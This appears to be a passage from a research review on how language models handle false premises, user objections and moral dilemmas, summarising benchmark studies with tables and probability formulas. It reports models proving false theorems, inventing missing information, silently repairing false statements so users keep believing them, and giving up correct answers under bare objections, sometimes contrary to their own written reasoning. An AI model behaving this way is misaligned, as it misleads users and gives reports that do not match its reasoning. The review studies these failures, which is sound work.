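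To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 32B with the instruction-tuned models they were developed from. The reasoning versions abstained less often, with an average drop of 24%, including in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information. When the researchers let s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it didn't abstain more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one set it abstained less often.

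This result rests on two pairs of models from early 2025. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B was used to classify responses as abstentions or not, and its classifications were correct in 88% of the cases that people checked.

Missing premises can also make a chain of thought much longer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens for questions with a missing premise as for well-defined ones. They often identified the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and quickly pointed out the gap.

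### False theorems

For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible but false theorems. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined these theorems. One original problem asked for all functions with a certain property, and its false version asked for a proof that a nonzero function with that property exists. They tested ten models on the 504 problems, each at its maximum reasoning budget. GPT-5 did best, but offered a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%.

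Some of these failures must be due to difficulty. The researchers also gave the models the original problems and compared the false theorems whose originals each model had solved with those whose originals it had not. These are the rates at which five of the models tried to prove false theorems, leaving out problems with a numerical or algebraic answer:

| Model | Original solved | Original not solved |
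|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |

GPT-5 was more than twice as likely to accept a false theorem if it couldn't solve the original. For Grok 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, solving the original made little difference, so lack of mathematical ability is a poor explanation of their failures. (A small model graded the original proofs, so some problems may be in the wrong column.)

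Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning uncritical acceptance of what a user claims. But deference to the user can't fully explain it. The models accepted the false theorem even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the theorem itself.

Newer models still struggle with altered theorems from research papers. *BrokenArXiv*, a test from the evaluation platform MathArena, pairs true statements with false versions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on 56 such pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 81.3% of the true statements correctly but only 60.7% of the false ones. Asking models to criticise and revise their own proofs did not reliably help, because they mostly tried to repair the proof instead of rejecting the statement.

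Results on false statements mean little without results on true ones. A better measure is

gap = P(rejects a statement, if it is false) − P(rejects it, if it is true),

which is zero for a model that rejects everything and for one that rejects nothing. If every error was a wrong verdict, Gemini's gap was about 42 points, and that of another model, GLM 5.1, was about 12.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, show that a test without true statements can be misleading. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 3,026 pairs of true and false statements. The gap between its verdicts on true and false statements rose from roughly zero to 27.5 points, so it did learn to tell them apart, but it also came to reject 51.5% of true statements. Its verdict still depended heavily on whether the prompt asked for a proof or a disproof. On an official test containing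 only false statements, its score rose from 40% to 87% when the prompt asked for a disproof, but only from 15% to 19% when it asked for a proof.

Outside mathematics, reasoning helps models a little with false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that take a claim for granted, with reasoning on and off, or at higher and lower levels. Reasoning improved accuracy by 2–11% on average. It also made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their remaining mistakes tended to be confident.

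### Failing to notice or failing to act

Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from reporting a fault. Suppose it earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. If every training problem has an answer, declining never earns anything, so even a wild guess does at least as well. Now suppose that some problems are unanswerable and that declining those earns a point. If a problem has probability q of being unanswerable, and the model would otherwise solve it with probability p, declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p. Declining is better when

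q > p / (1 + p).

For a model that solves half of the answerable problems, the threshold is one third.

Two experiments support this account. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved after training on written examples and human preferences, but fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that such reinforcement learning could reduce refusals by more than 80%. Adding 10% unanswerable mathematics problems to the training data largely restored refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

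These experiments show that training affects how models respond to a broken question, but they don't show whether the models noticed the fault. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate noticing a fault from acting on it. They gave unanswerable mathematics problems to five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. When a model failed to do so, they interrupted its chain of thought at several points and demanded an answer. In more than half of the responses that had run on without reaching a conclusion, the model correctly abstained when interrupted at one or more of these points.

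The researchers also asked the models at these points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. This is weak evidence of awareness because the request reveals that the problem is faulty. Their probes provide more useful evidence. By the end of the chain of thought, the probes could usually distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers used them to decide when to encourage a model to abstain, correct abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two points for both. The models' activations therefore contained usable information about the fault that their answers often did not reflect.

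Models' written doubts suggest the same. In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer. However, they also expressed doubt about answerable questions, so a mention of doubt doesn't prove that a model detected a problem. When the researchers counted doubts in the chain of thought as abstention, false alarms rose.

The evidence on false theorems is more mixed. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before solving the problem reduced its rate of false proofs by 34.1 percentage points. The instruction taught it no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to avoid many of these errors. But most of the improvement came from responses that solved the original problem without telling the user that the statement was wrong. This resembles how models repair suspected misprints in altered riddles, and it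 leaves the user believing a false theorem. GPT-5's failure rate was much higher on problems it couldn't solve, which suggests that it often did not detect the error.

Training that rewards answers probably explains much of why models fail on problems with missing premises, where the fault is often easy to find. But finding the fault in a hard false theorem can take as much mathematics as proving a true one, and making models more willing to decline won't make them better at that mathematics.

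### Evidence that arrives later

A premise can also fit the evidence at first and conflict with evidence that arrives later. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models evidence about cyberattacks in four to six batches. After each batch, the model had to name the group responsible, with all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers still in its context. The models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash with built-in reasoning off or at its minimum, rarely changed their first answer.

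A model is wrong to keep its first answer only if the later evidence favours another group, so a count of revisions doesn't measure how often the models should have revised their answers. The models may also have continued a pattern set by their earlier answers, as happened with the wrong sums in Sinha and colleagues' experiment on running totals. Nobody in these conversations told the models that they were wrong, which would have added social pressure to the evidence.

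## Do models keep to a position when a user disputes it?

Assistants from 2023 often gave up correct answers when a user merely asked if they were sure. Most reasoning models tested since then do so much less often, but a few still waver on 40–50% of their correct answers when the user keeps objecting. Models also make the opposite mistake of keeping an early answer after the user has supplied facts that overturn it. Research suggests that models treat whatever a user writes as evidence, often giving it too much weight, and that training on conversations makes them more likely to back down.

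### What an objection is worth

Suppose a model calculates that a bill of £84 split between six people comes to £14 each. If the user replies that there were seven people, the model should change its answer to £12. If the user only says "I don't think that's right" and the model switches to £16, it has changed its answer without a reason. If it keeps its answer of £14 after the user mentions the seventh person, it has failed to correct a mistake.

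A bare objection is still worth something, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and this user disputes 30% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If its confidence had started at 60%, the same objection would lower it to 39%, and on a yes-or-no question the model should switch answers. A second, independent objector of the same kind would lower the first model's confidence from 63% to 42%. The same user repeating the objection should lower it much less, and an objection from a user who disputes everything should not lower it at all.

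### Why counting changes is not enough

The number of answers a model changes after an objection doesn't show whether its accuracy rose or fell. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and each change 20 answers after an objection. The first gives up 4 right answers and corrects 16 wrong ones, so it ends with 92 right. The second gives up 20 right answers and ends with 60.

Two rates can. Let k be the share of right answers that become wrong, and c the share of wrong answers that become right. If a is the accuracy before the objection, then, as Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, sets out, accuracy changes by

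Δ = (1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below c / (c + k). With k at 10% and c at 30%, the break-even point is 75%. The same model would therefore gain from objections on a hard test and lose from them on an easy one.

### "Are you sure?"

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged five assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also dropped correct answers they had said they were confident about.

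In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 conversations in which a user disputed a model's answer, using ten models and seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The drop depended heavily on the wording. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23.

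All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because most of its original answers were right and changing a wrong answer can produce another wrong one.

Those models could write at most 200 tokens per reply, and typically wrote a few dozen words. Lee tested how much the limit matters, using small open models with thinking mode off and multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

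| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

When given room to write, the Qwen models corrected far more of their wrong answers than without it, and gave up about as many right ones or slightly more. OLMo-2 started at 76.6% on ARC, above its break-even point of 74.2%, so its small loss there fits the break-even rule, but the loss is within the margin of error.

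Lee concludes that short replies hide self-correction. This is probably true, but the objection itself may cause little of the correction. The models gave their first answers without writing out any reasoning, so the long reply to the objection was also their first chance to reason. Replacing the objection with a neutral message, such as a request to explain the answer, would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning alone.

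### Reasoning models under repeated objections

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put 700 factual questions to nine models that they class as reasoning models, at default sampling settings. Each correct answer then met eight objections in random order. Some were bare doubts, some claimed expertise or majority opinion, and some named a wrong answer. These shares follow from the paper's counts:

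| Model | Correct at first | Of these, changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 621 | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52% |

Claude 4.5 was the most accurate model before the objections and the least steady under them. Most changes were temporary. In every model, the most common pattern was to stay wrong for at least two rounds and then return to the right answer. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective objections for every model, while claiming expertise generally had little effect.

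Several models averaged higher accuracy after the objections than before, which the researchers take as a sign of error correction. But they challenged only answers that were initially correct, so the later average seems to cover an easier set of questions. The study therefore measures k but not c, and a model that never changed any answer would get a perfect score.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) isolated the effect of thinking mode in a second study, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B gave up 30.1% of its correct answers on one set of questions and 37.1% on another. With it on, those figures fell to 12.0% and 17.5%.

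They also examined the chain of thought when an answer first changed from right to wrong. With thinking mode on, the written reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of these cases. For example, on a question about where tonsillar tissue is found, the model worked through the options again after a single "Are you sure?", concluded that C was correct, and then answered D. The rates are based on fewer than 100 changed answers per set. Another language model classified what the reasoning had concluded, and GPT-4o agreed with 86% of those classifications in a sample.

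If the finding holds up, the model derived the right answer in these cases and then wrote something else, so the failures were not in its inference. *AbstentionBench* similarly found that models expressed doubts in their reasoning and then answered anyway.

### When the user changes the facts

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests models in conversations where each message can make an earlier answer wrong, though the user never objects. The researchers split complete instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which would take three hours. The last fragment adds that two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

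The researchers tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. Average performance fell from about 90% when the whole instruction came in one message to 65% when it was split into fragments across several messages. The paper elsewhere gives the average drop as 35% and 39%, so its size is approximate. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, the researchers also gave the models all the fragments at once, as a list.

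Performance in the best conversations fell only a little, but the gap between the best and worst conversations about the same task grew a lot. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information arrived.

Models can repeat old material after a user explicitly tells them to drop it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested ten models on conversations in which a user rejected a proposal or replaced a requirement. The old material appeared in 446 of 748 new errors after a rejection and in 201 of 649 after a replacement. Some of these responses may only have mentioned the material, because the count included explanations and code comments.

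Models can abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but they can also keep an early guess after being given facts that refute it, so they don't simply favour the latest message.

### Do a model's own statements fit together?

A model can also contradict itself when neither the prompt nor the user introduces a contradiction. Some checks for this don't require knowing the right answer. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and their probabilities must add up to 1. If a model puts rain tomorrow at 70% and no rain at 45%, someone who bought a bet paying £1 on each outcome at those prices would spend £1.15 and get back exactly £1. Cheng and colleagues' model for detecting false theorems failed a related check because its verdicts depended on whether the prompt asked for a proof or a disproof.

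A model's confidence before the user responds must also equal the average of its confidence after an objection and after no objection, weighted by how likely each is. In the earlier example, the model starts at 80% and should expect an objection 38% of the time. Its confidence should fall to 63% if the user objects and rise to 90% if the user doesn't, which gives a weighted average of 80%. A model that loses confidence at every objection and never gains any from acceptance is incoherent, even if each loss looks reasonable.

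These checks all miss another kind of incoherence. Both halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without someone knowing. But the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that the sentence is absurd to assert, because asserting something normally implies that you believe it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested such sentences on Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, with reasoning on and off. The models judged whether each sentence made sense when said by a speaker called Robin. Overall, they accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, so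 the models had not just memorised that the words are odd.

The researchers then checked whether each model's judgements about Robin agreed with one another. They asked what she would say in each of twelve situations and, separately, which situation she might be in if she said a given sentence. The two answers should be connected by

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

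If a model answers that Robin would never say something in a certain situation, it should rule that situation out when she says it, but the models often did not. For example, most models answered that Robin would not say the paradoxical sentence if she had good evidence for a claim but believed the opposite, then accepted that situation as an explanation when she said it. Models without reasoning failed to rule out 2–34% of the situations they should have, depending on the model family, and models with reasoning failed to rule out 27–58%.

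The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their chains of thought. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models recall a rule about the paradox and apply it, rather than working out their judgement from what the speaker believes. Such template matching would explain how the verdicts can look human while the judgements behind them disagree. But the models judged Robin's assertions, so the study doesn't show how often they contradict their own stated beliefs.

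### Three explanations

Models may give way because training rewards responses that people approve of. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response they preferred. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with a user's misconception higher than a brief, truthful correction 95% of the time. However, some of the tendency to agree with users was present before reinforcement learning began.

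The second explanation is that models treat the user's text as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a seemingly credible source than when it came from the user, and they followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. Their answers shifted about as much when the prompt said that only a private grader would see them as when it said that the user would.

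Models that were more resistant to users were also more resistant to good evidence. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a more credible source, the models adopted 27% and 98%. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them follow reliable sources less often. Lee found a similar trade-off in Qwen3-4B. Changing the model's activations to stop it from giving up right answers also stopped nearly all its corrections of wrong answers.

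The private-grader result is evidence against the idea that models are seeking approval in the moment. Training towards approval could still be a cause, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist when there is no one to please. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise the word "sycophancy" because it implies calculated flattery, while the studies they reviewed had not tested whether people perceive the responses that way.

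The third explanation is that a model has no stored commitment to its earlier answer. A person who works something out usually remembers doing so, and roughly how sure they were. A model computes each reply from the text of the conversation, which normally contains its earlier answer but often not the reasoning behind it. If nothing in the text records how firmly the model held that answer, a single objection may influence the next reply as much as the answer does.

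Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, come closest to testing this. They studied 13 versions of open models, mainly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to release, and read each answer from a single token. They measured a suggestion's influence as

push = ln(p₀(own) / p₀(suggested)) − ln(p(own) / p(suggested)),

where p₀ and p are the probabilities of an answer before and after the suggestion. For an ideal reasoner facing the objector in the first example on a yes-or-no question, the push is always ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, however confident it was. Firm answers survive because they start with a bigger lead.

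When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, it shifted the models toward B by an amount that varied by a factor of two or three at most. The strength of their initial preference for their own answer varied much more, so the models mostly kept answers they held firmly. Even models with only pretraining gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, which supports the view that models treat a user's opinion as evidence.

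When the same sentence came after the model's answer, the further-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when it came before the answer. Several switched almost as often on their firmest answers as on their weakest. Purely pretrained models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, so later training must have increased the tendency to switch. In one model family, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on written examples, and preference training then reduced it. The models may simply have been completing a familiar dialogue pattern in which an apology follows an objection.

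The results on firm answers fit the third explanation but don't establish it. The pretrained models also had no stored commitment, yet they changed their answers less often under bare objections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so the right training can make a model respond to its earlier confidence.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A better test would start with equal numbers of right and wrong first answers, measure both k and c, and include a control condition in which a neutral follow-up replaces the objection. It would then vary three things independently.

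- **Who sees the reply.** If the model is seeking approval, it should give way less when the user can't see the answer. The other two explanations predict no difference.
- **How informative the objector is.** The prompt would state how often this user disputes right and wrong answers. On the evidence account, a user who disputes both equally often should have no effect, and one who disputes right answers more often should make the model more confident.
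- **What record the model has.** In some conversations, the model would see its earlier working and stated confidence. If it lacks a stored commitment, this should reduce k, ideally without reducing c.

The last comparison needs another control, because the model's written working is also evidence for its answer. In some conversations, the experimenter would attribute the same working to another assistant. If the working helps the model keep its position equally under both labels, the model is weighing arguments. If it helps more when labelled as the model's own, that would suggest the model can use a commitment when there is one in the text.

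None of this would detect a habit that a model learned from training on approval and that it shows no matter who is reading. To detect such a habit, researchers would have to train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same conversations and reward only one of them for agreeing with users.

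## Are models' choices consistent when values conflict?

Models' choices in moral dilemmas are far from random, and they usually shift in one direction as the stakes rise. But rewording a dilemma or swapping the order of two options can reverse a model's choice. Averaging over many versions of a question hides these reversals, which partly explains why some researchers find coherent values in models and others don't. Much of the evidence comes from models with thinking mode off, or from studies that don't report whether it was on.

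### Testing without an answer key

Informed people disagree about what a doctor should do when a patient wants to keep her hereditary heart condition secret from her brother. A researcher who marks one answer as correct is therefore partly testing whether the model shares the researcher's values. Researchers can instead test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, whatever those choices are.

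The most common requirement for consistency is transitivity. If a model judges lying worse than stealing, and stealing worse than gossiping, it should judge lying worse than gossiping. If it instead judges gossiping worse than lying, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three acts can reproduce them. A program that ranked acts alphabetically would also meet this requirement, so consistency doesn't show whether a model has good reasons for its choices.

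### Seven kinds of wrongdoing

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, one act was a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the other was the US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

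Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of acts, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets across the five models. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with thinking mode off. The researchers read the probability of each choice from the model's first token, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

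They checked each set against three standards:

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | The model agrees with one ranking on every pair with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive ranking | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing a complete ranking at random for each question | 13 of 60 |

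GPT-5.2 did best, with a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6. DeepSeek had a weak ranking in 9 sets but never a decisive one.

Random answers would produce a weak ranking in far fewer than 36 sets. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 two-way questions (0.24%) form a ranking, so a model that answered at random would probably not produce one in any of the 60 sets. But a model can also produce a ranking by favoring the option in one position. If A always appears before B and C, and B before C, a program that always picks the first option will rank them A, B, C. If the experimenter reverses the order, the ranking reverses too.

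In the fifth severity block, Gemini and Llama each ranked 20 of the 21 pairs differently under the two presentation orders. On those pairs, each model must have favoured the same position both times, regardless of which option was there.

Of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, 26 produced a different ranking, or different cycles, when the order was reversed. Even a swap between two neighbouring principles counted as a change. In GPT-5.2's most severe block, for example, only authority and sanctity changed places.

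### When a ranking fits but a mixture doesn't

A set can pass the weak test and still fail the mixture test. Suppose a model picks x as worse than y with probability 0.9, y as worse than z with probability 0.9, and x as worse than z with probability 0.55. The set passes the weak test because all three probabilities are above one half and agree with the ranking x, y, z from worst to best.

Now suppose that the model's answers come from drawing a complete ranking at random for each question. In 10% of draws, x is not above y, and in another 10% at most, y is not above z. Both therefore hold in at least 80% of draws, and in all of those x is above z. A mixture would need the third probability to be at least 0.8. In general, it requires

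P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

and here the left side is 1.25.

The opposite can happen too. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 fit a mixture, but the majority choices form a cycle. This is the voting paradox, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking produce an inconsistent majority. (With seven principles, the inequality is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers used a computer to check each set against combinations of all 5,040 rankings.)

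Wasson and colleagues see little evidence that models draw on several moral rankings, because so few sets passed the mixture test. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, seem to conclude the opposite. They had seven open models repeatedly compare pairs of items, including the possible victims of a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles persisted even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of options fixed. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking.

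These findings are compatible, because a mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking does without fitting them exactly. Chawla and colleagues also had the models compare the populations of US cities, a task with correct answers. It took about three rankings to account for the answers of DeepSeek-R1 14B, and about three for those of Qwen 2.5 14B. Differences in values can't explain that, so the extra rankings may reflect patchy knowledge or sensitivity to the prompt. The same could be true of extra rankings in moral choices.

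### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers over prompts and presentation orders before they analyse them. The average can produce a ranking that the model never gave:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | x, z, y |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | y, x, z |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | x, y, z |

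When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study by Regenwetter and colleagues (2025). Gemini passed the mixture test when its sets were averaged, although it had failed in every individual set.

Averaging makes this outcome more likely. If several sets each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. The average can also fit when the sets themselves don't, if they fail in opposite directions. For example, averaging 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.45 gives 0.5 each time, which fits an equal mixture of all possible rankings.

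In Wasson and colleagues' tables, the averaged rankings of DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini match none of those models' individual sets. The researchers report this for DeepSeek, Grok and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in both presentations of the fourth severity block. Averaging also doesn't always make choices more consistent, since Llama's averaged choices contained 11 cycles among the 35 possible groups of three principles, more than any of its individual sets.

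The shared ranking may reflect how bad people find each act rather than principles. In every block, people had rated the violation of physical care as more severe than the violation of loyalty, so a model that ranked acts only by how bad people find them would also put physical care above loyalty.

If a model has a real preference but also leans towards whichever option is listed first, averaging over both orders cancels the lean and reveals the preference. The average describes the model's overall tendency, but it is a poor guide to the answer someone will get by asking once.

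### Are larger models more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case for coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

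Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models' preferences fitted this formula better. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle also fell with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the counts before fitting the utilities. If a model reversed its choice whenever the order changed, the pooled data would make it look indifferent rather than inconsistent. The result is therefore compatible with strong order effects.

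Pooling explains less of the conflict with the newer study than one might expect, because the two studies nearly agree when compared on cycles alone. Wasson and colleagues did not average their sets of choices, and their published tables list 39 cycles among 2,100 groups of three principles, or 1.9%. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of the groups. A set of 21 choices fails if it contains even one cycle, so a low rate of cycles can still make 24 of the 60 sets fail.

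The two studies differ more in what they count as coherence. Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's pooled preferences form a consistent order, and find that they usually do. Wasson and colleagues also test whether the order stays the same when the presentation changes, and find that it usually doesn't. The choices differ too, since many pairs drawn from Mazeika and colleagues' 500 varied outcomes must be easy to decide, while the acts within each of Wasson and colleagues' severity blocks are about equally bad. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring cycles and utilities in the 500-outcome data separately for each presentation order.

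### The same dilemma in other words

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models as agents that had to act or hold back. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. In another, it can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who previously declined one because of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks what happens to her data, and the agent is supposed to link to the privacy policy without going into detail.

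The researchers treat either choice as defensible and require four things of a model, whichever it makes:

| Condition | What changes | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The wording, in five paraphrases | Keeps its verdict |
| Monotonicity | The stakes, in five steps | Keeps its verdict or shifts in one direction |
| Decisiveness | Nothing, as the same case is run many times | Nearly always gives the same verdict |
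| Avoiding dominated options | New facts lead everyone involved to favour one option | Chooses that option |

Each model went through 10,500 trials, 3,500 per scenario. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.7. Libert and colleagues don't report whether thinking mode was on. They combined the four scores by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, so a zero on any condition gives zero overall. The last column shows the largest difference between paraphrases at a single level of stakes:

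| Model | Leak | Data question | Upgrade | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
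| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

A shift of 99 points means Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. This was the largest shift among 15 combinations of scenario and stakes, so it isn't typical. A model that changes its verdict as the stakes rise may also be easily swayed by wording near the point where it changes. Even so, wording meant to carry no moral information shifted eight of the nine models by more than 50 points in at least one combination.

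The models handled changes in stakes better. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost little and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

Decisiveness was the most common weakness. On the data question, six models scored below 0.2, which the researchers attribute to verdicts close to a coin flip. But they calculate this score after averaging over the five paraphrases. Suppose a model always disclosed the details under two wordings and never under the other three. Its answer to each prompt would be predictable, but its average disclosure rate would be 40% and its decisiveness only 0.04. Some of the apparent indecision may therefore be sensitivity to wording, which is already counted as instability.

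A model that chooses consistently can fail to change its answer when the facts change. On the data question, Claude nearly always disclosed the details. It still insisted on disclosure after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent when either choice was defensible but chose correctly once the new facts settled the question.

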